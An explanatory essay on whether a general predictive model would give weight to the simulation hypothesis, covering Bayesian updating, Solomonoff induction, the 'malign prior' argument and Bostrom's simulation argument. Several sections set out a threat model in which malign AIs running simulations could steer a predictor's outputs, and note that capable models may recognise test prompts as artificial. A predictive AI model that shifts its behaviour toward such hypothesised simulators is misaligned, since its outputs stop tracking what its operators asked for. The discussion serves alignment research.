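# Would a pure predictor consider that it is in a simulation? General hypothesis search, anthropic priors and the simulation hypothesis

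## What does it mean for a predictor to consider that it is in a simulation?

The simulation hypothesis is that someone in a larger world is running a computation that produces everything one observes. Philosophers have mostly discussed it as a question about people, but a version of it applies to machines that only predict. A system that forecasts the next frame of a video or the next word of a document does better the more it captures of the process that produces them, and one candidate for that process is a computer in a larger world. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) argues that a predictor with a general enough way of searching for explanations would give this candidate some weight without being asked to, and that the weight could distort the system's outputs.

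The argument requires only that a predictor have some probabilities and a rule for revising them. The predictor doesn't have to reflect on its own existence, as the word "consider" may suggest.

### Log loss, priors and Bayes' rule

A predictor is a system whose only task is to give accurate probabilities for its next observations. The standard way to score it is log loss, which penalizes each prediction by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits. It is 1 bit for an event given a probability of 50%, about 0.15 bits for one given 90%, and about 6.6 bits for one given 1%. Giving probabilities higher or lower than the true ones doesn't reduce the average penalty. If a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, predicting heads at 70% gives an average penalty of 0.88 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for predicting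 50% and 1.10 bits for predicting 90%. Language models get most of their training on this penalty, applied to each token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text.

One way to arrive at good probabilities is to keep several hypotheses about what produces the data and to shift weight among them as data come in. A hypothesis has a prior probability before a piece of evidence arrives and a posterior probability afterwards. Both words are relative to the evidence in question, as the encyclopedia entry *Bayes, Bayes' Theorem, Bayesian Approach to Philosophy of Science* explains, so yesterday's posterior serves as today's prior. Bayes' rule connects the two:

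P(H given D) = P(D given H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here H is a hypothesis, D is the data, and P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses. With only two hypotheses, odds are easier to work with. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the data's probability under the first hypothesis to its probability under the second. To predict the next observation, the system averages the predictions of all its hypotheses, weighting each prediction by the current probability of its hypothesis.

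So a predictor considers the simulation hypothesis when that hypothesis has a share in the average. A neural network doesn't need to store this share as a number, as long as its outputs are what they would be if the hypothesis had that share.

### The camera

Hubinger and colleagues use the word "camera" for the process that turns the state of the world into the data a predictor sees. They take the idea from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Christiano and co-authors, whose example is a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens, the footage may look the same as if the diamond were still there. A predictor is scored on how well it predicts the footage, so to do well it has to model both the world and how the world reaches the lens.

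For a language model, the camera is the whole process of data collection. Things happen, people write about them, some of the writing ends up on the internet, and someone scrapes, filters and tokenizes it.

A system trained on text may also model what produced the text. Andreas argued in 2022 that training text is evidence about the causes that generated it, an idea that *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes up. The most efficient way to compress a document may therefore involve encoding what its author knew, believed and meant to convey. Hubinger and colleagues expect a strong model to capture the author's surroundings too, in less detail the further they are from the author, because what people write depends on what is happening around them.

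A predictor can treat its camera in two ways. With a fixed physical camera, it considers only real data-collection processes in the ordinary world, something like "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022", though it may be unsure of details such as when the scraping stopped. A general inductor leaves the nature of the camera open. It considers potentially all computable procedures that could generate its data, including "my data come from simulated cameras", and weighs them by Bayes' rule. Solomonoff induction, an idealised scheme that considers every program able to produce the data, is the standard example.

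Whether a predictor considers that it is in a simulation does not depend on how much it knows about simulations. A predictor that always takes its data to come from a fixed physical camera might forecast a philosophy seminar on the simulation hypothesis nearly word for word, yet never consider another source for its own data. The forum post *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* assumes something similar, namely that the model has a limited hypothesis space and cannot consider that aliens are simulating the whole world. Making this assumption does not ensure that a trained model will satisfy it.

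### Anthropic capture

The term "anthropic capture" comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where it refers to a way of controlling an AI. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward. Hubinger and colleagues use the term for a danger, because the simulators may not be friendly.

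They worry that if a predictor gives real weight to its training data having come from a simulation, it must also give weight to whatever the people or machines running that simulation might do next, including suddenly altering the world. They also worry that future malign AIs, if they are running the simulation, could push the predictor towards almost any output by choosing the simulation's parameters.

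The predictor could give the simulation hypothesis a high weight from the start. A future superintelligence might run many simulations of the predictor to influence it, and a predictor that took this into account would lean towards believing it is simulated, whatever input it received.

The input could also raise the weight on the simulation hypothesis. When people give a language model some text to continue, the model treats the text as an observation and infers which states of the world would most probably have led to it. Hubinger and colleagues call this conditioning. For example, if you learn that you will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, you can conclude that it was in the ground yesterday. Improbable text shifts the inference towards improbable worlds. Their example is a lucky output from a true random number generator, because such suspiciously convenient events may happen more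 often in simulations.

If a network learns a very general prediction algorithm, one that searches over whatever might explain its data, it will consider the simulation hypothesis as a side effect of that search, even if nobody builds the hypothesis in and training doesn't reward it. Hubinger and colleagues give this as their reason for not relying on the hope that a network with limited capacity would spend none of it on the question. That hope rests on the fact that predicting web pages doesn't require a view about simulations.

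That claim is conditional on the predictor being a general inductor, and whether training favours one is a separate, open question. The claim is also weaker than it may sound, because a search over all computable data-generating procedures includes nearly everything. The simulation hypothesis could be included with a weight of 10% or with a weight too small ever to matter, and Hubinger and colleagues give no figure.

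### Characters who think they are simulated, and inputs that look fake

Two much more ordinary things can pass for a predictor that takes its data to be simulated.

Many texts include people who believe they live in a simulation, and a competent predictor of text has to reproduce them. Hubinger and colleagues see no problem with this unless the predicted people get evidence that real people wouldn't have and act on it. For example, a company might run its business by having a language model continue an interview with Bill Gates. The predicted Gates might work out from the questions what the company is doing with his answers, decide that he is in a simulation, and react unpredictably. Even then, the belief belongs to the character, and the predictor itself may give no weight to the possibility that its training data is simulated.

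A predictor may also conclude that a particular input is artificial. If a video subtly violates the laws of physics, a sensible guess is that it is an animated film. If a document is too good to be true, the sensible guess may be that somebody wrote it as a prompt to extract a prediction, and the model might then continue with more prompt where the user wanted an answer. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably hide this from a capable model, because some things are much easier to check than to fake. For example, it is easy to confirm a factorisation by multiplying two large primes, but hard to find the primes. They consider the problem a nuisance that developers will have to fix anyway, since a model that only lengthens prompts is useless. People make films, prompts and test environments on physical computers in the ordinary world, so all of these are consistent with the predictor's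 data coming from a fixed physical camera.

The simulation hypothesis concerns the source of all the predictor's data, including its training data, its current input, and the physics textbooks it might use to judge either of them. If the hypothesis is true, the ordinary parts of the data are just as simulated as the odd ones. So when a model remarks that a scenario looks staged, that is evidence that it suspects that particular scenario, but very little evidence about whether it gives any weight to the simulation hypothesis.

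### What the data can settle

Suppose a predictor has only two hypotheses. It assigns 99% probability to a physical hypothesis, that its data comes from ordinary data collection in the ordinary world, and 1% to a simulation hypothesis.

Suppose both hypotheses give the same probability to every possible observation. The ratio in Bayes' rule is then always 1, and the odds stay at 99 to 1 for ever. More data of any kind, however cleverly chosen, cannot move them. (This version is also harmless, since the average of two identical predictions is that same prediction.)

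Now suppose the simulation hypothesis gives a 1% chance each day to some visible break, such as the text dissolving into static, while the physical hypothesis rules it out. Each quiet day multiplies the odds of the simulation by 0.99. After 100 quiet days that comes to 0.99^100, or about 0.366, and the probability of the simulation hypothesis is

0.01 × 0.366 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.366) ≈ 0.0037

or about 0.37%. A hundred days of evidence have not cut it even to a third of where it began. A thousand quiet days would bring it below one in two million, so the data do work eventually against a simulation that is liable to break on any day. But log loss puts hardly any pressure on the hypothesis in the meantime. Over those first 100 days, a predictor that carries it pays about 0.009 bits more, in total, than a predictor that never had it.

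Under a simulation hypothesis, the break can also come late. Suppose everything runs normally for 999 days and the simulators step in on day 1,000. The first 999 days are no evidence against this hypothesis, because it matches the physical hypothesis on everything so far. It differs only about what comes next, as anthropic capture requires. Its prior probability is limited because the break could come on any of a great many days, and the prior has to spread its weight over all of them.

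By the same arithmetic, an unlikely input could greatly raise the probability of the simulation hypothesis. Suppose the input describes a one-in-a-million draw from a random number generator, and the simulation hypothesis gives that draw a 1% chance because simulators like convenient events. The ratio is now 10,000 in favour of the simulation, and its probability jumps from 1% to about 99%. This jump depends entirely on the assumption that simulators favour this draw. Without it, the probability stays at 1%. Somebody may also have simply typed the number into a prompt. Since prompts are common, that explanation would probably take a good deal of the probability that would otherwise go to the simulation.

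Users cannot solve this problem by choosing their inputs carefully because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, any text that might reassure the predictor could also appear in a simulation. Keeping inputs as ordinary as possible avoids raising the probability that the predictor assigns to being in a simulation, but it gives up much of the power to steer the predictions. For the separate risk that a model predicts the writings of a malign AI, Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking about a past in which such AIs were less likely. They see no similar way to lower the predictor's baseline probability of being in a simulation.

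The answer therefore depends mostly on the prior. How to choose one is an old question, known as the problem of the priors, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists it among the points on which Bayesians disagree. The 1% in the example was stipulated, and the predictor cannot learn from more data whether that is far too high or far too low for a simulation hypothesis. The prior has to be set on other grounds, such as how simple the hypothesis is to state or how many simulations one should expect there to be.

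## How does a general search over explanations come to include simulations?

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, considers every hypothesis that a computer can run and gives simpler ones a higher prior probability. This prior is called the universal prior. No real machine can fully run the scheme, but it shows what follows when a predictor doesn't limit the explanations it considers.

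### Programs as hypotheses

Suppose the data so far are a string of bits, x. Let U be a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other computer given the right program. U reads its program bit by bit from an input tape and writes bits to an output tape, where it can't erase them.

Each hypothesis is a program for U. A program fits the data if its output begins with x, and whatever it outputs next is its prediction. Any program whose output differs from x at any point is ruled out. This is Bayes' rule in its simplest form, because every program assigns the observed data a probability of 1 or 0.

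For the prior, imagine feeding U with coin flips. The chance that the first ten flips spell out a particular ten-bit program is 2^(-10), or 1 in 1,024, and each further bit halves it. The universal prior probability of x is the chance that U, running on random bits, writes something that begins with x. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, gives it as

M(x) = the sum of 2^(-length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

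The sum leaves out any program that only adds bits to a shorter program already producing x, because including it would count the same coin flips twice. A string's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For example, a string of a million ones has a very short description, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself.

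To predict the next bit, divide one sum by another. The probability of a 1 after x is M(x followed by 1) / M(x). Suppose the data are 0101 and only three programs fit: one of 10 bits that continues with 0, and two of 13 and 14 bits that continue with 1. Their weights are in the ratio 16 to 2 to 1, so the next bit is 0 with probability 16/19, or about 84%. (The real sum has infinitely many terms. Some programs also fall silent after x, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes how to rescale them.)

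Programs like these can also describe a world with chance in it. A program can start with a description of a random process and continue with the bits that settle each chance event. For a fair coin, the description is "copy the rest of the input", and the record of the tosses follows. Each toss adds one bit to the program and so halves its weight, which matches the probability of one half for each outcome. Hutter shows that M(x) equals, up to a constant factor, a weighted average of essentially all the probability distributions that a computer can approximate, where a distribution of description length K has weight 2^(-K).

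### What a predictor gains by ruling nothing out

Take any computable source of data, and let K be the number of bits in the shortest instruction that makes U imitate it. If U runs on coin flips, there is a 2^(-K) chance that the flips begin with that instruction, and from then on U behaves exactly like the source. All the other possible inputs can only add to the sum. So for every string x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(-K) × (the probability that the source gives to x)

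Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides turns this into a statement about log loss:

total loss of M on x ≤ total loss of the source on x + K bits

This is the dominance bound, which Young (2026) derives in much the same way in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*. K doesn't grow with the data, so if a source takes 1,000 bits to describe, the universal prior's average loss over a million observations is at most 0.001 bits per observation higher than that of a predictor that knew the source from the start. The bound holds for every string, even one the source was unlikely to produce, and for any computable predictor in place of the source.

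*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) proves the same for weighted averages in general. If an average includes a hypothesis with prior weight w, its total loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most -log2(w) bits. In the earlier example, with 99% on the physical hypothesis and 1% on a simulation, the predictor can lose at most about 0.0145 bits more than the physical hypothesis. Its extra loss, which was 0.009 bits after 100 quiet days, could never have grown beyond this.

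However, the bound limits the total loss but not its timing. A predictor could match the true source for years and then lose 10 bits on a single observation by assigning about 0.1% probability to an outcome that was certain under the true source. We would expect a late, confident mistake like this if the predictor had given most of its weight to a hypothesis in which simulators intervene.

### Worlds inside programs

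*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) splits an explanation of someone's observations into two programs. One computes a universe from its initial conditions and laws. The other, the pointer, specifies where in that universe to read off the data. Hutter uses a video camera to stand in for the observer, so the pointer has to specify where the camera is, which way it faces and what it can pick up. The explanation's length is the combined length of the two programs.

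Without the pointer, a tiny program could pass as an explanation of any finite data. A program that counts in binary forever, writing out 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on, will eventually write every finite string, including a complete record of our universe (if the record is finite). But specifying where in the sequence that record starts takes about as many bits as the record itself contains.

The pointer can aim at a computer's memory instead of a physical camera. Some computable universes may contain beings who build computers, and some of those computers may simulate a world like ours, including its cameras and web scrapers. A program that computes the outer universe also computes those computers. If the program includes a pointer to the right part of one computer's memory, it can output exactly the same data stream. It then belongs in the sum like any other program whose output begins with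 x.

Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, goes further by considering a program that computes all computable universes. The program can be short because it only needs to list every possible program and run them in turns. It runs one step of program 1, then one step each of programs 1 and 2, then one step each of programs 1, 2 and 3, and so on. Schmidhuber points out that computing every universe this way may take much less information than computing ours alone. Creatures that evolve in one of these universes would not know how long the computer spends on the others between two moments of their lives.

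Hutter uses this kind of program to show that any explanation has a second explanation that produces the same data stream. The second one replaces the program for our universe with the program for all universes, and extends the pointer so that it first picks out ours. This adds only a constant number of bits to the total length. Nobody in a larger world is running the all-universes program, so this isn't yet the simulation hypothesis, which requires the outer universe to contain simulators and the pointer to find their computer.

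Nobody has to add the simulation hypothesis to Solomonoff induction. As Hutter stressed in 2006, the class contains every computable hypothesis from the outset, including those no one has thought of. Leaving simulations out would require a rule, and the rule couldn't be based on output, since a simulated stream and an unsimulated one can be identical. It would have to exclude simulators based on how each program produces its output. Requiring a fixed physical camera is a rule of this kind, because it admits only pointers to real data-collection processes in the ordinary world.

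A general search includes simulations because it gives every hypothesis in its class some positive weight. Its preference for short programs affects only how much weight they get. Sterkenburg argues that the universal prior is reliable because of dominance, which any prior has if it gives every hypothesis in the class some positive weight, and doubts that simplicity adds anything to the explanation. If that is right, the breadth that makes the predictor reliable also brings in simulation hypotheses.

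### When the roundabout program is shorter

A hypothesis can be in the sum and still have a negligible weight. Mark Xu's forum post *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which sets out an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, gives a reason to think that simulations might do better than that. Suppose the data are what a certain person types. Xu lists four kinds of program that could predict the next keystroke:

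- simulate the person and their immediate surroundings;
- simulate the whole Earth and check what that person types;
- simulate the whole universe from the beginning of time and check what that person types;
- simulate a different universe that has reason to simulate ours, and output what the person types in that simulation.

The universal prior gives more weight to shorter programs, regardless of how long they take to run, so a program that performs an enormous computation can still get a lot of weight. The universe probably had a simpler beginning than the Earth did, so a program that starts there may be shorter than one that starts with a description of the Earth. But one person's typing is harder to pick out from an entire universe than from a simulation built around that person. Xu thinks the shortest direct program could well be one that simulates our universe and picks out the typing.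 A program that simulates a different universe would be even shorter if that universe were simple enough and the typing easy enough to find in it.

A detour can make a program shorter, as Xu shows with an invented programming language called python^10. It works like ordinary Python, except that every letter or digit outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. The computer deletes any that don't. But Python's "exec" command takes text in quotation marks and runs it as ordinary Python. A program with 1,000 letters of code would take 10,000 letters to write directly in python^10. With exec, it takes 40 letters for the command, a few brackets and quotation marks, and the original 1,000 letters.

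So nearly every shortest program in python^10 is a Python program in a wrapper. If the designers of python^10 had built in a security feature that Python lacks, those programs would lose it because they all pass through exec. Xu worries that the shortest explanation of our data might likewise pass through a universe whose inhabitants have their own aims.

The example proves that a shortest program can be roundabout, but not that ours is. The exec command is built into the language, whereas a program that goes through another universe has to describe that universe, whose inhabitants then have to simulate ours. Xu's candidate for a simple universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. It takes very little code to run, but whether the roundabout program is shorter than a direct one depends on how many bits everything else takes, including the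 pointer.

### Classes that cannot express the hypothesis

Some predictors can't consider simulations, even without a rule against them, because none of their hypotheses describes one. In a Markov chain of order 3, for example, the probability of the next symbol depends only on the previous three. If the symbols are bits, there are eight possible triples, so eight numbers describe the whole chain. A predictor can start with a prior over these numbers and update it by Bayes' rule, but no setting of them represents the hypothesis that someone is running a simulation. Nor can any setting represent the idea that everything will change on day 1,000, because three bits of memory aren't enough to count the days.

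Such a small class is also too limited to predict most things we care about. If a novel names a character on page 1 and again on page 200, a Markov chain of order 3 can't use the first mention to predict the second. A small class works well only when it happens to contain something close to the truth.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18, in arithmetic that wraps round at 19. The function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. If the class consists of the 361 straight-line functions, the only one that fits takes 0 to 0. But there is an equally small class of 361 functions that all begin with x³ - 4x², and the only one of those that fits takes 0 to 9. The three observations fit both classes equally well, so a preference for straight lines has to come from something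 other than the observations. If that preference is wrong in a given case, the predictor will do badly however much data it sees.

A general class has the advantage of avoiding that bet, because it includes both functions. Shrinking the class to exclude simulations may also exclude the best explanation of the data.

### The choice of machine

The universal prior depends on which universal machine one uses to measure program length. The usual reply is the invariance theorem. Switching machines changes every description length by at most a constant, because any universal machine can imitate any other after reading a fixed translation program. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that researchers in algorithmic information theory, which studies description length, therefore treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove theorems that hold for all universal machines.

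But the constant can be large. Hutter's 2006 paper counts 100 bits as a reasonable size for such constants, and 100 bits can change the weight of a hypothesis by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. A change that large hardly affects how a predictor behaves in the long run, but it can determine whether the simulation hypothesis starts out at 10% or at one in a trillion trillion. The invariance theorem holds both for a universal machine with a very short built-in command for running a universe full of simulators and for one on which every such program needs a long preamble.

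Neth makes the point with a simpler case. After ten zeros, we would like the predictor to expect another. "Zeros forever" has a shorter program than "ten zeros, then ones" on a natural machine, but a longer one on some other universal machines. Young proves that a weighted average of universal priors over all universal machines is itself a universal prior, so averaging only replaces an arbitrary choice of machine with an arbitrary choice of weights.

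Defenders can point out that the disagreement fades as data accumulates, because any two universal priors almost surely converge on the same probabilities for everything still to come. This includes their probabilities for a sudden break in the data, so if no break ever comes, both will eventually stop expecting one. But the theorem doesn't establish when this will happen, and until then a predictor's expectations may still depend heavily on its machine.

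Ebtekar and colleagues offer a newer reply, which is to give the machine access to all the information the predictor's builders have, such as the contents of the internet, and measure the length of programs that can look things up there. If that information includes a better programming language, a short program can fetch it. The researchers prove that a rival can beat this predictor by at most the information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in what the machine can look up, plus a small constant. This makes the choice of machine much less arbitrary, because it depends largely on what the builders know. The class still includes simulations, however. A machine that can look up the laws of physics can describe the ordinary world more briefly, but it can also look up the rules of the Game of Life and everything people have written about simulating universes.

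### A prior that nothing can compute

The other standard objection is that no algorithm can calculate the universal prior. Calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs will ever output x. Some programs run for a very long time before they output anything, others run forever without any output, and no general method can tell the two apart. One can still approximate M(x) by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and defenders of the universal prior regard it as an ideal for practical methods to approach.

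The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument in 1963 that limits how close they can get. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence in which each bit is the one the predictor gave the lower probability (or either bit, if it gave both 50%). The predictor loses at least 1 bit at every step. The sequence is computable, since a program can run the predictor and choose each bit this way, and a rival predictor that used this program would lose nothing. So no computable predictor can have the dominance bound against all computable rivals.

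Neth argues that the replies to the two objections undermine each other. The first reply is that the choice of machine does not matter because predictions converge, and the second is that an uncomputable prior can be approximated. But by Putnam's argument, every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then they are not guaranteed to converge. Neth cites a result by Nielsen and Stewart that they may, with positive probability, move towards complete disagreement given the same evidence. A defender can keep convergence with a prior that no person or machine could use, or choose a usable approximation and accept that an arbitrary choice may affect its predictions forever.

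One could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences. Neth replies that this would assume more about the world than that it is computable, and Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid such assumptions. One could also say that the approximations are only tools for reporting a prior that is itself uncomputable, but Neth doubts that a physical system can have such a prior.

The dilemma is serious for anyone who hopes to use the universal prior as a neutral standard, and it means that a real predictor's weight on the simulation hypothesis will depend partly on how its builders chose to approximate that prior. But it gives no reason to expect that weight to be zero. Putnam's argument shows that a computable predictor must rule out some computable sequence built to defeat it, but that sequence need not involve simulations. A search that tries many programs and gives up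 on each after a fixed time will still keep any simulation program that is short enough to be tried and fast enough to finish.

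## How probable does the simulation argument make it that an observer is simulated?

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed estimating the probability of the simulation hypothesis from the number of simulated people for every unsimulated one. His paper, "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?", assumes that a computer running a suitable program could have conscious experiences like ours.

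### Three alternatives

Bostrom calls a civilisation posthuman once it has developed the technologies that already look physically possible, above all very powerful computers. A posthuman civilisation could run ancestor simulations, which recreate its own past in enough detail for the people in them to be conscious. Bostrom argues that at least one of these statements must be true:

- almost no civilisations at our stage ever become posthuman;
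- almost no posthuman civilisations run ancestor simulations in significant numbers;
- almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

The argument for this list depends on how much computation the simulations would need. Bostrom estimates, as Carlsmith (2022) reports in *A Stranger Priority?*, that simulating all of human history would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10^42 operations per second. Even at the high estimate, one such computer could simulate all of human history in a millionth of a second. The estimates are this low because they assume the simulators take shortcuts. The simulators leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, show distant stars only in as much detail as our telescopes can detect, and edit the memories of anyone who notices a mistake.

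So far the argument is empirical, because it concerns civilisations and what their computers can do. Bostrom then adds a step that no measurement of computing power could establish. It concerns rational credence, the degree of belief a reasonable person would have. Anyone who knew that almost everyone like them was simulated should be almost certain of being simulated too.

The argument doesn't establish which of the three statements is true. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that its proponents recommend giving them roughly equal probability, with nothing to favour one of them, which would put the simulation hypothesis at about a third. Bostrom suggested an even split in 2003, but in 2008, according to Carlsmith, he tentatively put the simulation hypothesis at around 20%.

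### The simulated fraction

Let f_p be the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, f_i the fraction of those that run ancestor simulations, and N the average number of simulations that each of these runs. If H people live in an average civilisation before it becomes posthuman, each civilisation contributes H unsimulated people and, on average, f_p × f_i × N × H simulated ones. H cancels out, so the simulated fraction of all these people is

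f_sim = (f_p × f_i × N) / (f_p × f_i × N + 1)

Suppose 1 civilisation in 1,000 becomes posthuman, 1 in 100 of those runs ancestor simulations, and each of these runs a million. The product is 10, so there are ten simulated people for every unsimulated one, and f_sim is 10/11, or about 91%. If each ran only a thousand simulations, f_sim would be about 1%. If each ran a trillion, simulated people would outnumber unsimulated people by ten million to one. Bostrom expects N to be so large that f_sim is close to 1 unless f_p or f_i is tiny.

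Cancelling H assumes that civilisations that run simulations have, on average, as long a history beforehand as those that don't. Carlsmith gives an example where this fails. One civilisation of 10 people runs 1,000 ancestor simulations, and another of a billion people runs none. The formula gives a simulated fraction of 500/501, but only 10,000 of the more than a billion people are simulated, or about 1 in 100,000.

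One of the two repairs that Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) offer in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* is to assume that civilisations that don't run simulations have at most a million times as many people, on average, as the early stages of those that do. About 100 billion people have been born on Earth so far. If that is typical of the early stages of simulating civilisations, the assumption fails only if the others average more than 10^17 people, which at 20 billion per generation would take about 100 million years. If each simulating civilisation runs a trillion simulations, then even at the full factor of a million, unsimulated people could make up more than 1% of the total only if non-simulating civilisations outnumbered simulating ones by more than 10,000 to one. In that case, either very few civilisations become posthuman or very few posthuman ones run simulations, and Bostrom's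 list includes both possibilities.

The other repair uses what we know about our place in history. It ranks people by how close their birth was to the creation of the first one-megahertz processor. A history contains at most one person with rank one billion, however long it lasts and however large its population. If most histories that reach the computer age are simulated, then so are most people with that rank. *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* reports serious errors in both repairs, found while putting them into formal logic, and proves corrected versions that it describes as much less impressive. These versions close the gap but weaken the argument somewhat.

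### From a fraction to a credence

Under Bostrom's bland indifference principle, if a fraction x of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and nothing suggests that your own experiences are more or less likely to be simulated than theirs, your credence in being simulated should be x. In the example above, it should be 10/11. Bostrom compares this to learning that 60% of people carry a certain stretch of DNA that has no visible effects. With no other evidence, you should be 60% confident that you carry it.

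Elga (2004) argues for a narrower principle in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is in his moon base, about to destroy the Earth, when he gets a message from people who never lie. They write that they have created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, with exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. They will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should be 50% confident that he is the duplicate, and so should surrender.

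The supporting argument uses a simpler case in which researchers duplicate someone called Al overnight. In the morning, Al and the duplicate wake up in indistinguishable states. The researchers also toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, and the result doesn't affect the duplication. On waking, Al should assign heads a probability of 10%, and learning "I am Al" shouldn't change that. Elga adds that the probability should also stay at 10% if Al learns "either it was heads and I am Al, or it was tails and I am the duplicate".

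To support this last claim, Elga imagines that the researchers let only one of them wake: Al if the coin lands heads, the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knows only that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. But someone would wake in this state however the coin landed, so waking is no evidence about the coin.

The even split follows by arithmetic. "Heads and I am Al" has a 10% probability when the only alternative is "tails and I am Al", and also when the only alternative is "tails and I am the duplicate". Those two alternatives must therefore be equally likely, and since tails has a 90% probability, each gets 45%. "Heads and I am Al" must be 5%, because heads has a 10% probability given "I am Al". That leaves 5% for "heads and I am the duplicate", so Al should be 50% confident of being Al.

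Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) argue that this reasoning is circular, because the claim about waking up can be justified only by assuming indifference. The arithmetic supports their objection. If Al were 90% confident of being Al, learning the either-or statement would raise Al's credence in heads from 10% to 50%. That credence stays at 10% only if Al already considers the two identities equally likely. Elga's story still makes indifference attractive, but someone who rejects indifference can reject the claim about waking up too.

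Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects more broadly that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. Al knows the chance of heads, but nobody has told Al of any chance of being the duplicate. Elga is uneasy about the principle because it would let Dr. Evil protect the plan by filling the moon base with hundreds of brains in vats, each with Dr. Evil's experiences and each facing torture if it surrenders. The other side could reply with thousands, and Dr. Evil with millions.

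Even if Elga is right, Bostrom needs a broader principle. Elga's covers only people in the same world whose experiences are indistinguishable, and Bostrom accepts that an ancestor simulation probably wouldn't reproduce anyone's experiences exactly. His bland indifference principle therefore has to cover people who differ in many details.

### Evidence that might tell the two apart

*Are You a Sim?* (Weatherson, 2003) shows that the details of an observer's experience can cause trouble. In its example, a perfectly rational person called Rat stubbed a toe last night while listening to bootleg recordings, watching baseball, drinking vodka and thinking about the simulation argument. Hardly anyone else has had such an experience. Weatherson defines a "suman" as either a human who has had such an experience or a simulated person who hasn't. Because the experience is so rare, nearly all simulated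 people are sumans and nearly all humans aren't.

Suppose more than 90% of people are simulated and more than 85% are sumans. If Rat's credences in being simulated and in being a suman equal those fractions, Rat must give at least 75% credence to being a simulated suman. But simulated sumans haven't had the experience, and Rat remembers having it. So the principle can't hold for every property.

Weatherson argues that no purely formal rule can keep the principle for "simulated" and drop it for contrived properties like "suman", since one can just as well take "suman" as basic and define "simulated" in terms of it. Calling "simulated" the more natural property doesn't help either, because evidence normally bears on natural properties. For example, seeing green emeralds can make us confident that emeralds are green.

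According to *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism* (Birch, 2012), Bostrom accepted in a 2005 reply that the principle applies only to credences before one updates on more specific evidence. On this reading, Rat starts with credences equal to the fractions and then updates on the stubbed toe. The stubbed toe makes it very unlikely that Rat is a suman if simulated people are much more common than humans. It leaves the probability of being simulated unchanged only if such an evening is equally likely for both kinds of people.

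Weatherson sees no good reason to assume that the evidence favours neither side, which doesn't follow from having no reason to think it favours one. Evidence may also consist of more than experiences. On some theories of knowledge, a person who sees a real dagger has different evidence from a simulated person who sees a simulated one, even though neither could tell the difference. Rat's evidence could then rule out that Rat is simulated.

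If ten simulated people and one human all use that reply to conclude that they are human, ten of the eleven will be wrong. A defender of the reply can say that the ten have worse evidence than the human, but none of the eleven can check which kind of evidence they have.

Carlsmith describes a case in which the details of your evidence clearly don't affect how likely you are to be simulated. You wake up in a white room with the number 3 on your hand. A sign says that God has created nine simulated people and one unsimulated person, put them all in identical rooms, and given each a different number from 1 to 10, drawn from a hat. If you trust the sign, you should be 90% confident of being simulated. Nobody else has the 3, but each simulated person was as likely to get it as the unsimulated one. The simulation argument depends on our own evidence being like the 3 in this respect.

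The philosopher David Chalmers calls evidence that raises the probability that someone is simulated a "sim sign", and evidence that lowers it a "nonsim sign". A glitch in physical reality would be a sim sign. The size and complexity of our universe might be a nonsim sign, if simulators tend to build smaller and simpler universes. Suppose there are ten simulated people for every unsimulated one, but only 1 in 1,000 simulated people sees a universe as large and complex as ours, while all unsimulated people do. By Bayes' rule, seeing such a universe changes the odds from 10 to 1 in favour of being simulated to 100 to 1 against.

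Chalmers therefore compares us only with "humanlike" beings, those with roughly the same major signs as humans. He argues that most such beings are simulated unless there is a "sim blocker", for example because simulations can't be conscious or because they take too much computing power. Carlsmith objects that this leaves open which beings count as humanlike. If only those with exactly your experiences count, you have no particular reason to expect that most of them are simulated.

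### Can simulated people trust what they know about computers?

Birch's main objection is that the argument requires selective scepticism. We need good evidence about the physical limits of computing to estimate how many simulations there are. But the indifference principle applies only if we lack good evidence about anything that would settle whether we are simulated, such as whether our hands are physically real. Surely we know at least as much about our hands as about planet-sized computers. If we trust all this evidence, we can conclude that we aren't simulated, and if we trust none of it, we can't estimate the number of simulations.

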